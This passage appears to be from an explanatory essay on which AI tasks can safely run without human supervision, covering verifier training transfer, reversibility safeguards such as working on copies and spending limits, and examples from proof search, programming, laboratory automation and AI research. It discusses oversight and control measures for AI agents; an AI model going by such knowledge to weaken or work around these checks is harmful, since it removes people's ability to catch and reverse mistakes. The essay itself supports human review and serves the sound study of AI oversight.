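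Developers can also train a model on tasks they can check and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't. Some evidence suggests that it does, but the benefit may shrink. Extra training raised OSVerify's rejection rate by about 19 percentage points on the competition problems but by only about 4 on the research-level problems, none of which had appeared in its training. Nie and colleagues could measure this because they had the answers. Without answers, developers would have to predict how much of the skill had carried over.

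The third approach is to allow more freedom where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Engineers can make more actions meet that condition by letting an agent work on a copy of the data, keeping backups, limiting its spending and delaying any release until people have had time to object. These measures lower L in the earlier formula without requiring a better estimate of q.

People can reverse a mistake only if they notice it in time, and small mistakes add up. An agent that makes 10,000 changes with a 1% error rate makes about 100 errors. Many copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at once, so engineers should consider the total harm that all the changes could do.

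### What can run unsupervised now

AI systems can already search for formal proofs without supervision once people have agreed on the statement to prove. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and several independent kernels can check a successful one. People still need to read the statement and decide whether the result is worth having. Searches for counterexamples or better programs can also run unsupervised if an exact evaluator scores every candidate and a separate check confirms the best one.

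An automated system can also do much programming without supervision. It can look for bugs overnight and reproduce each one in the real code before reporting it, as Specula does. It can write and test changes in a copy of a project that nobody else uses. Adding those changes to software that other people maintain is riskier, because maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests in METR's study. Newer models may do better, but a project should measure that before it drops human review.

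The laboratory experiments best suited to running unsupervised are cheap and safe, and use an instrument that measures almost exactly what researchers want to know. CAMEO's search for an alloy met these conditions. A-Lab's robots could mix and heat powders without much supervision, but its software misidentified the products, so experts should check the identity of a new material before anyone announces it. Clinical trials are far from ready to run unsupervised, because a mistake can injure people before anyone notices it.

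People still direct most AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that people remain in control at Anthropic, and that much of the speed-up comes from researchers using AI models as assistants. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. An agent can run many training experiments alone, since a benchmark score comes back quickly and a failed run wastes only computing time. An agent shouldn't decide alone whether the resulting model is safe to release, because nobody knows how often such decisions are wrong and a bad one may be impossible to undo.
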